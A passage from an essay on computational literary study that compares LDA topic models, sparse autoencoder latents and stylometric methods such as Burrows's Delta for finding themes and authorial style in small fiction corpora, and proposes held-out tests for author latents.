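The figure for "fortune", for example, is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375.

A researcher has only the words, so the software works backwards from them to find the topics and proportions that best explain them. In the passage above, each "fortune" has an 80 per cent chance of coming from the courtship topic (0.3 / 0.375). In a passage that is 90 per cent navy topic, the chance is 13 per cent. LDA can therefore distinguish the fortune that makes a suitor attractive from the one that Captain Wentworth wins at sea in *Persuasion*.

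LDA does not use word order, so it represents "She married for money, not love" and "She married for love, not money" as the same document.

### Themes in 3,346 works of fiction

In *Significant Themes in 19th-Century Literature*, Jockers and Mimno (2012) applied LDA to 3,346 works of British, Irish and American fiction published between 1750 and 1899. Novels needed more preparation than the news articles and scientific abstracts that most people use LDA to study. Characters' names tend to form their own topics, so the researchers removed names and other unwanted words, 5,631 in all. Whole novels gave vague topics, so they split the books into 631,577 passages of about 1,000 words. They also kept only the nouns, which gave the clearest themes, though they acknowledge that this may lose the attitudes adjectives express and the actions verbs describe.

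Jockers and Mimno set their topic model to produce 500 topics. Each topic has a label that summarises its word list, such as "Female Fashion", "Enemies" or "Convents and Abbeys". They did not test whether other readers would choose the same labels, and they consider it self-evident that the word lists are thematic.

They mainly asked whether men and women wrote about different things. The topic "Female Fashion" took up more than twice as large a share of women's novels as of men's. To test whether chance could produce this gap, they shuffled the novelists' genders among the novels 1,000 times, keeping each novel's topic proportions fixed. The real averages for men and women were 21 and 22 standard deviations from the shuffled averages. A difference this large would remain significant after any correction for having 500 topics to choose from.

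They also used a bootstrap to check whether a few books were responsible for a result. This method repeatedly draws novels at random with replacement and recalculates the average each time. "Female Fashion" appears in small amounts in most women's novels. "Enemies", a topic about war, is spread much less evenly. In the 20 novels that use it most, all by men, it accounts for an average of 12 per cent of the words.

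These tests overturned one of Jockers's earlier findings. The topic "Convents and Abbeys" had seemed unusually common in the 145 anonymous books, which suggested that authors hid their names when they attacked the Church, but two books accounted for most of the effect. The topic's label was also misleading. Women favoured words such as "abbess" and "sisterhood", while men favoured "monks" and "brotherhood", so Jockers and Mimno decided that "Convents and Monasteries" would have been a better name.

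A classifier that used only the topic proportions identified an author's gender correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one that used very common words and punctuation. The paper does not report the accuracy of always guessing "male". Its table of gender scores implies that men wrote about 56 per cent of the books with known authors, so both results are well above that baseline.

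### Topics and the eleven concepts

Some of the 3,346 works are also in the corpus that Mahran and Simbeck used for their SAEs, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Jockers and Mimno | Mahran and Simbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 3,346, by men, women and unknown authors | 37, by ten women |
| Categories | 500 topics, labelled afterwards | 11 concepts, chosen beforehand |
| Material scored | Passages from the books | Short prompts written for the test |
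| Words used | Nouns other than names | All words |
| Meaning of gender | Whether a man or a woman wrote the book | Whether a prompt refers to men or women |
| Test against chance | Shuffled labels | None |

Gender is prominent in both studies, but their results on it cannot confirm each other. Jockers and Mimno removed the pronouns that probably drive the best "male" latents, and Mahran and Simbeck have no male authors to compare with their ten women.

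The missing comparison with men also affects the other concepts. Marriage, the second most common primary concept among Mahran and Simbeck's latents, is not among the 25 topics that best separate men's books from women's in Jockers and Mimno's study, although their 500 topics include at least one on marriage. Marriage may have been almost as common in men's fiction. Women used 18 of the 25 topics more than men did. Five of those 18 concern feelings ("Tears and Sorrow", "Pity", "Affection", "Grief and Sorrow" and "Happiness"), and five more concern children and their care. Mahran and Simbeck found few latents for emotion. Both findings can be true, since a topic can be typical of women's novels and still be rare in them, but the difference suggests looking again at how well Mahran and Simbeck's short prompts capture feeling.

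The topic list is more useful for showing what the eleven concepts leave out. Flowers, illness, clothing, faces and tea all help distinguish women's fiction from men's, but none has its own concept.

Running LDA on the same 37 novels would give a closer comparison, but the topics would be much coarser. Jockers and Mimno had about 1,260 passages for each topic. The 37 novels would make at most 7,600 passages of the same length, enough for six topics at that ratio. The ratio isn't fixed, so a researcher could still fit 50 topics, but each would be based on far fewer passages.

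### How reliable topics are

Nobody has a list of the topics LDA should find, which is the same basic problem SAEs have. Researchers long judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the models that predicted best also had the most meaningful topics. Participants saw five of a topic's most probable words and one intruder from another topic, in random order. If the topic makes sense, the intruder should be easy to find, as "apple" is among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". In a second task, they read the start of a document and chose which of four topics did not belong to it.

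*Reading Tea Leaves* trained LDA and two related models on about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and eight people did each task. The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA that lets topics occur together, generally predicted unseen text best, but people were least likely to spot the intruders (items added that did not belong) in its output. The same problem may affect SAEs judged by reconstruction error, which also measures fit without regard to meaning.

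Because human tests are slow and expensive, researchers replaced them with automatic coherence scores. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁)P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

If "marriage" and "fortune" each occur in 10 per cent of short stretches of text and occur together in 4 per cent, their NPMI is log(4) / −log(0.04), or 0.43. It would be 0 if the words occurred independently and 1 if they only ever occurred together. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

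Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically tested its topics on people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly scored highest on NPMI. People found D-VAE's intruders more easily but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. The correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the texts used to calculate NPMI. Even the best automatic measures showed a difference about a fifth of the time when people saw no meaningful one.

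The human scores also have limits because they depend on what the judges know, so topics from a closed literary corpus need judges who have read the books. One of LDA's topics contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", and only 23 per cent of people spotted the intruder. It is a good topic for the *New York Times*, which prints property listings, but someone unfamiliar with the newspaper might not see the connection. Likewise, "curricle", "barouche", "gig" and "phaeton" might baffle an online worker, while regular readers of Austen would recognise four kinds of carriage.

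How much a topic model's errors matter depends on what the topics are for. *Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, points out that someone browsing a large library can skip a document filed under the wrong topic. When the topics are used to judge an SAE, each of those errors counts against a latent that may be right.

In fiction, topics often track authors instead of subjects. In *Authorless Topic Models*, Thompson and Mimno (2018) trained LDA on 1,206 science fiction novels by 245 authors. More than half the topics were specific to particular authors, whether the model had 125 topics or 1,000. One was a list of names and places from Anne McCaffrey's dragon novels. Another came mainly from Isaac Asimov, though its first words, "robot", "robots", "andrew" and "human", could suggest a general topic about artificial intelligence.

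One of their three measures is author entropy, which shows how widely a topic's words are spread among authors:

H = −Σ P(author | topic) × log₂ P(author | topic)

Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of authors who would produce the same score if they all contributed equally to the topic. The McCaffrey topic has an H of 0.28, or about 1.2 authors, while a topic about schools and universities has an H of 6.79, or about 111. The Asimov topic, which is about robots, has an H of 3.42, or about 11 authors. Mahran and Simbeck's corpus has only ten authors, so the highest possible score is 3.32, and even a theme that all ten shared equally would score lower than the Asimov topic. The second measure is how much a topic's word probabilities change when they are recalculated without its main author. It would work better on a corpus of this size, and a researcher could adapt it for latents by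 comparing the passages that activate a latent in one author with those in the other nine.

Authors also overuse ordinary words, so removing names isn't enough. Thompson and Mimno identified the words that each author uses far more than others do and randomly deleted some of the excess before training. The model then produced a topic on magic and witchcraft that had been missing, and a robot topic that drew on several authors. Deleting the same words after training had little effect. A researcher therefore can't expect to repair an author-bound dictionary by hiding the names in its labels.

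The topics a model finds in a book also depend on the other books in the collection. The literary scholar Ted Underwood measured the pace of change in fiction with two models, one covering 1885 to 1984 and the other 1910 to 2009. Both used the same books for the years they shared, but change in 1978 was slow in one model and at a peak in the other. Topics from Jockers and Mimno's 3,346 works would therefore be a questionable standard for an SAE trained on 37 works, even for a novel that appears in both collections.

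### The sparse autoencoder as a topic model

The argument by Girrbach and Akata that SAEs are themselves topic models makes the comparison closer but also more problematic. Their continuous topic model adapts LDA from words to embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents whole documents. Instead of drawing words, it adds up arrows:

1. Draw topic proportions θ, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions to the embedding.
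3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, a direction close to that topic's average direction, and a strength.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add some random noise.

To get from here to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata assume that the contributions are extremely numerous and small but add up to a finite total, that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent once θ is known.

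Let s be the total strength of all the contributions, and let a = sθ be the list of each topic's share of it. The embedding D is then Wa plus noise, where each column of W is one topic's direction. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with topics in place of latents. The most probable values of s and θ for a given embedding are those that minimise

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + rs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ(1 − αₖ) log θₖ

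The first term is the reconstruction error, divided by twice the variance of the noise. The second penalises large total strengths, at a rate r. The last two depend on κ, which governs how the total strength varies between documents, and on αₖ, the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. Girrbach and Akata set κ and every αₖ to 1, which makes both terms zero. Since the proportions in θ add up to 1, s is simply the sum of the values in a, which leaves

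‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + r‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into the ordinary SAE loss, with 2σ²r as the penalty on latent values. Replacing the first assumption with a fixed limit on the number of active topics gives the top-k version, which Mahran and Simbeck used.

An earlier step in the derivation treats each topic's share of the total strength as equal to its proportion in θ, which is accurate only when κ is large, but the last step sets κ to 1. The third assumption also fits Austen poorly, because money and marriage often appear together in her novels. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that this assumption limits their result to SAEs with independent latents. Even so, an SAE and LDA both explain each document as a mixture of a few components that recur across the collection.

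They also turned SAE latents into word lists, merged them into between 50 and 500 topics, and compared these with the topics from eight neural topic models on five datasets of news, reviews and tweets. A language model judged the topics, partly by trying to find an intruder, a word that did not belong to the topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time for the SAE and 45 per cent for the next best model, where guessing would give 17 per cent. With 500 topics, the figures were 40 and 32 per cent. The SAE's topics also received the highest ratings for coherence and came second for diversity, which measures how much the topics differ from one another.

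These results are weaker evidence against older methods. The eight models did not include ordinary LDA, and the judge found D-VAE's intruders only 21 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Hoyle and colleagues chose among 164 settings for each model in their experiment, and people found intruders 70 to 80 per cent of the time for all three models, including D-VAE. The texts, word lists and judges were different, but a gap that wide suggests D-VAE was badly tuned in the eight-model comparison.

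### Topics built from latents

In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) applied LDA to counts of SAE latents instead of counts of words. They ran documents through Gemma 2-9B, a general-purpose language model, and through an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They then counted how many tokens in each document activated each latent above the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero values. Before they ran LDA on these counts, a language model removed latents for grammar and other matters unrelated to topics. Each resulting topic is a list of latent descriptions.

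They applied the same change to two other topic models and tested all three on eight collections, including poems and short stories. GPT-4.1 read a document and chose which model's topics described it better. The versions with latents beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was largest on poems, stories and short Reddit comments, where GPT-4.1 would prefer their topics about three times in four. In a check with 68 people on Wikipedia articles and poems, the correlations between human and automatic rankings ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

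One of the paper's examples is Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". Word-based LDA found its religious theme and two broad poetic ones. The version using Gemma's latents found religion as well as topics on history and on race. Critics discuss such themes, but a list of words can miss them. However, Gemma's training data included far more than poetry, and may well have included the poem and commentary on it. The result therefore does not show that latents from a model trained only on a closed corpus would do as well, since that model would not have been trained on any commentary.

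Zheng and colleagues also checked whether latents produce new topics or only new descriptions of old ones. They correlated the two models' topics across documents and paired them. More than 70 per cent of the latent-based topics on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills correlated at 0.5 or higher with their word-based match. Almost none did on poems, and most topics on stories were new.

The low figure for poems could mean that latents capture what words miss, but LDA's instability may be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues trained each model five times and measured how much the leading documents for each topic changed between runs, on a scale where 0 means no change. Word-based LDA averaged 0.77 across the poems, stories and Reddit comments, and the version with latents averaged 0.49. If two runs of LDA differ this much, an SAE's results could hardly match either run closely.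 A correlation between two LDA runs on the same poems would have shown how high a score was possible.

### What agreement would show

A topic model and an SAE might both find marriage, money and the navy in Austen. The topic model summarises which words occur together, and the SAE summarises activations that carry much of the same information. Their agreement, like a match with a critic's theme, would not show that the language model uses a concept of marriage.

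Girrbach and Akata's derivation would also work without a language model. Multiplying each passage's word counts by a fixed table of random numbers gives a vector for that passage. Under LDA, a passage's expected word counts are a weighted sum of its topics' word probabilities, so its expected vector is a weighted sum with one direction per topic, as the continuous topic model requires. An SAE trained on these vectors could therefore find LDA's topics even though no network had learned to predict words.

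Disagreement between a latent and a topic can be more informative than agreement. When Charlotte Lucas explains her engagement without mentioning a sum of money, LDA is unlikely to assign the passage to a topic about fortunes. A latent that is active both there and in scenes about dowries, but not when characters discuss money for other reasons, would capture something that word counts miss. To look for such latents, a researcher could ask readers to mark passages about marrying for money, then test whether a latent improves predictions of their marks over topic proportions alone.

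### A fair way to match latents with topics

A comparison still needs a rule for deciding when a latent and a topic match. Reading the two lists of labels and picking out similar ones leaves too much to the researcher's judgement. Zheng and colleagues' method of comparing how topics vary across documents avoids labels altogether, and with a few changes it would suit a closed corpus:

1. Set aside a fifth of each novel's chapters before training the language model, the SAE or the topic model.
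2. For every held-out chapter, record each topic's share of the words and each latent's average activation per token.
3. Calculate the correlation between every topic and every latent across these chapters.
4. Pair each topic with a different latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
5. Shuffle the chapters on the latents' side, repeat the pairing, and do this a thousand times to see what chance would produce.

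Zheng and colleagues paired latents with topics greedily, taking the best available match at each step. This can miss the pairing with the highest total correlation. If latent A has correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with two topics, and latent B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same topics, the greedy method pairs A with the first topic and B with the second, for a total of 0.9, while the reverse pairing totals 1.4. The Hungarian algorithm, which they used in their stability test, always finds the highest total.

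The shuffling is essential because an SAE has so many latents that some will match a topic by chance. Austen's six novels have 269 chapters, so the held-out fifth is about 54. Even if latents and topics were unrelated, the best of 4,480 latents for a given topic would typically have a correlation of about 0.47 across 54 chapters, assuming the latents are independent and roughly normally distributed. A threshold of 0.5, which is reasonable for Zheng and colleagues' larger collections and 50 to 100 topics, would therefore be almost useless here. With 300 held-out chapters, the chance correlation would fall to about 0.21. Real latents overlap and are often zero, so shuffling gives a more trustworthy baseline than these estimates.

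The number of latents causes another difficulty. With 50 topics, one-to-one pairing leaves 4,430 latents unmatched, and if the SAE has split a theme among five latents, only one of them counts. Girrbach and Akata's merging step can solve this. If the researcher first combines the latents into 50 groups, using only the training chapters, the split theme can be matched as a whole, and the chance correlation across 54 chapters drops to about 0.30.

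The shuffling should also stay within each novel. If chapters by Austen could change places with chapters by Gaskell, a latent that responded only to Gaskell's style would match any topic about factories, since both would be high in her novels and low in Austen's. The shuffle would remove that pattern from the baseline and make the match look significant. Shuffling within novels keeps the differences between books and authors in the baseline, so a latent has to follow the topic from chapter to chapter to do better than chance.

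## Comparison with authorship studies

Nobody disputes that Austen wrote *Emma*, though readers may disagree about whether it is a novel about class. Craig points out in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies* that most modern texts have secure attributions based on external evidence, such as a title page or the word of a well-informed contemporary. Austen's novels appeared anonymously in her lifetime, and her brother named her as their author soon after her death. Attributing a book to one author simplifies a little, since editors and collaborators also shape it, but the attribution doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

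Authorship is therefore a firmer standard than theme for testing an SAE, though it is still only a reference standard because it is a fact about the novels, not the model. But before training an SAE, researchers can test whether a model has learned an author's style by measuring how well it predicts a book by that author that was not in its training data. If the model has learned the style but the style does not appear in the SAE's dictionary, the model is unlikely to be the cause. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, also provides baselines for the SAE because its methods can identify authors without a neural network.

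### Burrows's Delta

The best known of these methods is Delta, which the Australian literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It relies on the commonest words in a language, such as "the", "of" and "but". Authors use them at different rates, mostly without noticing, and the habit is hard to imitate. Delta first converts each word's frequency in a text into a z-score, then averages the differences between two texts:

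z = (f − μ) / σ

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here f is the word's frequency in the text, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its frequency across the collection, and n is the number of words counted. The researcher attributes a disputed text to the candidate with the smallest Delta.

Suppose a researcher counts three words in a disputed text and in the known works of two candidates, and gets these frequencies per 1,000 words:

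| | the | very | upon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the collection | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disputed text | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| Author A | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Author B | 35 | 3 | 2 |

The table leaves out the means because they cancel out when one z-score is subtracted from another. Delta is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 for author A and (0 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 for author B, so A is the closer match. The raw differences would favor B, since they add up to 5 for A and 3 for B. But A's difference of 5 is all in "the", whose frequency varies so much from text to text that 5 is only one standard deviation. B differs by two standard deviations on "very" and two on "upon". Burrows rescaled the frequencies to "treat all of these words as markers of potentially equal power".

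Burrows demonstrated the method with the 150 most common words in verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration, according to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, tested it on three English novels by each of 25 authors, and on collections of the same size in French and German. They used a clustering program to sort each collection into 25 groups. Cosine Delta, a variant that compares the angle between two lists of z-scores, did best. Its groups scored above 90 per cent for agreement with the true authors over a wide range of word counts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

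Delta is also easy to inspect. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, split each distance into the contributions of individual words. In the example above, "very" and "upon" each account for half of author B's distance. Readers can recognize these words without a label, whereas somebody has to describe a latent before it means anything to them.

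Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results with 500 to 2,000 words, far more than the 150 that Burrows began with. A list that long includes content words as well as grammatical ones. In the English novels that Evert and colleagues used, the words ranked just above 900th include "gold", "Robert", "sky" and "honest". A Delta based on 1,000 words therefore reflects some of an author's subjects and characters as well as unconscious habits.

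### The Federalist Papers, Oz and Austen's characters

Stylometry's most famous success concerns *The Federalist Papers*, essays from the 1780s supporting the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both had a claim to the same twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted 70 function words, such as "by" and "upon", which do grammatical work and carry little meaning of their own, and concluded that Madison had written the disputed essays. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) calls their study a seminal example of authorship attribution. Both men were arguing the same case to the same readers, so subject matter could not distinguish them. The problem was unusually simple because there were only two candidates. Craig reports that commentators have generally been pessimistic about cases with more.

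The fifteenth Oz book, *The Royal Book of Oz*, has a similar history. It was published under the name of L. Frank Baum, the creator of the series, after he died, but scholars now believe that his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote it. In 2003 the statistician José Binongo reached the same conclusion using multivariate analysis, which looks for patterns in the frequencies of many words at once. As with the essays, the two candidates wrote about the same things, in this case an imaginary country and its inhabitants.

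Burrows had earlier applied this kind of counting to Jane Austen's novels, whose authorship was not in question. In *Computation into Criticism* (1987), he studied the thirty most common words in the speech of 47 of her characters. Marilyn Butler described the results in her review for the *London Review of Books*. The sociable Admiral Croft in *Persuasion* uses "we", "us" and "our" 24.58 times per 1,000 words, more than anyone else in Austen. Lady Catherine de Bourgh in *Pride and Prejudice* has the lowest rate, 2.13. Lydia Bennet, who likes telling stories about herself, uses "was" eight times as often as Mr Collins. He talks constantly about his patroness, Lady Catherine, and uses "her" almost eight times as often as Lydia.

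Function words can therefore carry more meaning than they seem to. A latent that responds to "we" could track an author's habits, a character's sociability or plain grammar. Craig describes the critic Stanley Fish's objection that nothing in a formal pattern determines its meaning, so critics can interpret the same pattern in any number of equally legitimate ways. A labelling model shown Admiral Croft's speeches could likewise read a meaning into the pattern and call the latent "sociability". Unseen passages would show that this label was wrong if the latent was just as active on the rare occasions when Lady Catherine says "we".

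Burrows also found that Austen's characters have much in common in how they speak. Miss Bates and Henry Tilney talk quite differently, but both would sound out of place in a novel by Henry James or E. M. Forster. A test of author latents therefore needs enough text from each novel to average over its speakers, since a few pages of Lady Catherine's speech would misrepresent Austen's style.

Butler wondered whether thirty grammatical words could represent the effect of a whole novel, and she thought Burrows should have compared Austen with her contemporaries as well as with much later writers. Mahran and Simbeck's corpus would allow some of that comparison, since it includes Frances Burney and Susan Ferrier. But Ferrier wrote dialect speech and Austen did not, a difficulty Butler mentions, so a latent for Scots words could separate the two writers perfectly without capturing anything about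 Ferrier's own prose.

### Small models trained on one author each

The authorship study closest to the literary proposal is *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, in which Stropkay, Chen and colleagues used language models in place of word counts. They chose Austen, Baum, Dickens, Fitzgerald, Melville, Thompson, Twain and Wells, and did the following for each author with ten different random seeds:

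1. Set aside one of the author's books at random.
2. Take one continuous stretch from each remaining book, in proportion to its length, to make a training text of 643,041 tokens.
3. Train a small GPT-2 model from scratch on this text until its loss falls to 3.0, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.
4. Measure the model's loss on the book set aside and on books by the other seven authors.

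Each model has eight layers and activation vectors of 128 numbers. With GPT-2's usual vocabulary, each has about 8 million parameters, roughly a fifteenth as many as Mahran and Simbeck's ten-author model. Stopping every model at the same loss keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise one might have learned its author more thoroughly than another.

Every held-out book had its lowest loss under the model trained on its own author, for all eight authors and all ten seeds. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. For seven authors, the difference in loss between their own books and other authors' books was significant (p < 0.001) after one or two passes through the training text, but for Twain this took 77 passes. The ten runs are not fully independent, since Twain has only six books on the list and at least one must have been held out more than once.

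Stropkay and colleagues also turned the losses into a distance between authors. If Lⱼ(i) is the loss of author j's model on author i's text, the distance is:

d(i, j) = ½ × [Lⱼ(i) − Lⱼ(j) + Lᵢ(j) − Lᵢ(i)]

The terms of the distance can be regrouped into two differences. The first, Lⱼ(i) − Lᵢ(i), is the extra loss from using author j's model on author i's text, and the second, Lᵢ(j) − Lⱼ(j), is the extra loss from using author i's model on author j's text. A book therefore does not count as distant just because it is hard for every model to predict. Baum and Thompson came out close together, and Austen and Thompson far apart.

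Some of these authors are easy to separate. Austen died in 1817 and Fitzgerald began publishing novels a century later, so an Austen model could do badly on Fitzgerald just because English had changed. Pronin and Kazartsev found a strong effect of period in 639 Russian works from the eighteenth to the twenty-first century, which tended to cluster by date. Baum and Thompson are a much better test because they wrote about the same country for the same readers within a few decades of each other.

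The disputed Oz book had a lower loss under the Thompson model than under the Baum model, in agreement with Binongo. Stropkay and colleagues then tested both models, which had been trained only on Oz books, on one non-Oz book by each author. Each book had a lower loss under its own author's model. This control tests whether the Baum model had learned more than which inhabitants of Oz he preferred to write about. It used only one book per author, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs systematic testing across genres and subjects.

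The texts also retained characters' names. This hardly matters for Austen, whose novels have different casts, but the author of a series may bring back characters she invented. If Thompson reused any character who first appears in the fifteenth book, the model trained on her later books had an advantage on that book unrelated to style.

Stropkay and colleagues retrained the models on altered texts to find out which kinds of words the models relied on. One version kept the content words and replaced each function word with a placeholder, and another did the reverse. A third replaced every word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "adverb".

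| Training text | Authors reliably distinguished | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 8 of 8 | < 0.001 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 | < 0.001 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 | 0.002 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 | 0.14 |

The difference between content words and function words was not significant (p = 0.10), so the experiment does not show that either kind matters more. The paper describes parts of speech as significantly worse than function words, but the p-value it gives for that comparison is 0.06. The "content" models also had some information about the rhythm of the author's sentences, because placeholders marked where the function words had been and how many came in a row.

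These results answer one worry about the literary proposal, that a corpus small enough to read might be too small for a model to learn anything specific from it. A model with 8 million parameters can learn enough about Austen from 643,041 tokens to predict an unfamiliar Austen novel better than models of seven other writers can. How abstract that knowledge is remains unclear. Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution*, trained models on 18 Latin church writers and generated new text from each. A classifier trained on the writers' real works then tried to identify which writer each new text was modelled on. It scored 0.72 out of 1 on text from neural networks and 0.84 on text from a much simpler program that picks each letter based on the few before it. The simpler program cannot represent anything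 like an author's outlook, yet its output was as recognisable as the real works.

Stropkay and colleagues did not train any SAEs, and they describe their models as a "black box" in which it is hard to recover why one author is preferred. Adding an SAE to these models would not help much. Representing the fact that a passage is by Austen would not improve the predictions of a model trained only on Austen, because every passage is hers. Her style affects all the model's predictions but never varies, whereas an SAE finds directions that are active on some inputs and inactive on others. To have a feature for Austen, a model must also be trained on other authors, so that recognising her style helps it predict the next word.

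### From style to training passages and latents

Another way to study style in a small model is to trace its output to the training books that influenced it. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg. They had it continue a sentence from a novel, then adjusted one copy of the model to make the continuation more likely and another to make it less likely. A training passage's influence score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The method assumes that learning a passage helped produce the continuation if learning the continuation changes the model's predictions for that passage.

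They tested this assumption directly on four continuations. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages from the training text, trained a new model, and measured its loss on the continuation. The loss was higher than when they removed passages chosen by three other methods, so the scores do identify text that the model relied on.

The published example is less clear about style. The prompt came from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe, and described confusion on reaching Centerville. The model continued with a garbled first-person account of a battle. The top-scoring training passage is from the same novel, and its most influential words include several uses of "I" along with "flag", "fires" and "bullets". Berdoz and colleagues present this as stylistic attribution, but Roe's book supplied both the first-person narrator and the battlefield, so the match could come from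 either his style or his subject. Gecko, a general text-matching model that uses no information from inside the trained model, also chose a battle scene from the same novel.

SAEs have done well on a different authorship question, whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran documents through Google's Gemma 2-2B, recorded the highest activation of each latent at four layers, and trained a simple classifier on these values. For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier on more than 930 stylometric measurements, including punctuation, parts of speech and function words. The scores below are the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, so guessing scores 50.

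| Detector | Texts similar to the training data | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Stylometric measurements | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 |
| SAE latents | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Only SAE latents with accurate descriptions | 95.2 | 88.2 |

The latents carried information about style that the older measurements missed, and they worked better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned model did. But latents from a model trained only on a closed corpus might not work as well, and the same caveat applies to the topics built from Gemma's latents.

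The latents that mattered most were often very narrow. In a version built to detect machine-written peer reviews, one of the best latents responds to the word "thorough" and another to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 by GPT-4o. When Dugan and colleagues used Gemma's ready-made SAEs on more general texts, the top latents mostly reflected where a document came from, such as web code or software licences. Novels from Project Gutenberg could offer similar shortcuts because editions differ in their conventions for dashes and quotation marks, so an SAE that seems to identify George Eliot could be detecting only her printer's punctuation.

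Labels that are too broad can also hide a stylistic latent. If a latent is active on "upon" only in Eliot's sentences, its label might just be "upon". Comparing activations across authors is therefore a better way to find author latents than searching the labels for authors' names.

### A test for author latents

No published study seems to have trained SAEs on a model of several novelists and checked whether the latents tell the novelists apart. Mahran and Simbeck's pipeline could do it with a different choice of books. Their corpus has only one novel by Ferrier, for example, so it leaves nothing of hers to test on. A suitable experiment might use five novels by each of ten authors:

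1. Set aside two novels by each author before training the language model or the SAE.
2. Train one language model on the other 30 novels and check that it makes use of authorship. Its loss on a passage from a held-out Austen novel should be lower when the preceding text comes from a different Austen novel than when it comes from Burney.
3. Train the SAE and record each latent's average activation in each of the 30 novels.
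4. Average these figures by author, then attribute the held-out novels with the Delta formula, using latents in place of words.
5. Do the same with ordinary word frequencies, using as many words as there are latents in the comparison.

Using one formula for both makes the result easier to interpret, because a trained classifier could identify an author from almost any list of numbers that is long enough. If the check in step 2 fails, there is no point in continuing.

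The held-out novels are essential because some latents will match an author by chance. A latent unrelated to authorship has a 1 in 4,060 chance of being most active in exactly the three Austen novels among the 30. In a dictionary of 4,480 independent latents, about one would do this for Austen, and about one for each of the other nine authors. A researcher who picked out these latents and scored them only on the training novels would wrongly conclude that about ten latents identify authors perfectly. Each of these latents would have only a 1 in 190 chance of being most active in its author's two books among the 20 held-out novels. Craig gives similar advice for all stylometry, and warns that researchers with a free choice of tests tend to find one that supports what they already believe.

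If some latents pass, it would be useful to know which words they respond to. Burrows's work gives a more precise prediction than "function words". For *Textual Analysis*, he clustered forty long poems, mostly from the later seventeenth century, using a list of 150 common words and then parts of that list. With 69 connectives and intensifiers, such as "but", "which" and "never", he could identify authors about as well as with the whole list. Using another 54 words, mainly articles, pronouns and common verbs, led to 14 errors out of 20, compared with four or five for the full list. Burrows suspected that this second group reflects genre, since dialogue and narrative use pronouns differently.

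If his finding holds for novels, Mahran and Simbeck's best latents should be poor at recognising authors. Most of them probably respond to words like "he" and "his", which belong to the group that worked badly for Burrows. Good author latents would be more likely to respond to words like "but" and "never". A researcher could test this by recalculating the author profiles from activations on connectives alone. The test would not be conclusive, because a transformer's activation on one word also carries information about the words before it. Retraining the model on texts with placeholders, as Stropkay and colleagues did, would be more reliable but take more computation.

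Beating Delta on whole novels may be impossible, because Delta makes so few mistakes on them. Short passages leave more room for improvement. Burrows found that accuracy falls as texts get shorter, though it stays well above chance. A researcher could cut the held-out novels into passages of a few hundred words and examine those that Delta attributes to the wrong author. Latents that often identify the right author for those passages would add information beyond the word counts.

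### Authors and their favourite subjects

A latent that identifies the author of every held-out novel may still be unrelated to style. The first pitfall Craig lists is assuming that texts separate by author because of authorship. If one author's texts are all tragedies and another's are all comedies, genre explains the difference equally well. Topic models of fiction have the same problem, since their topics often track authors.

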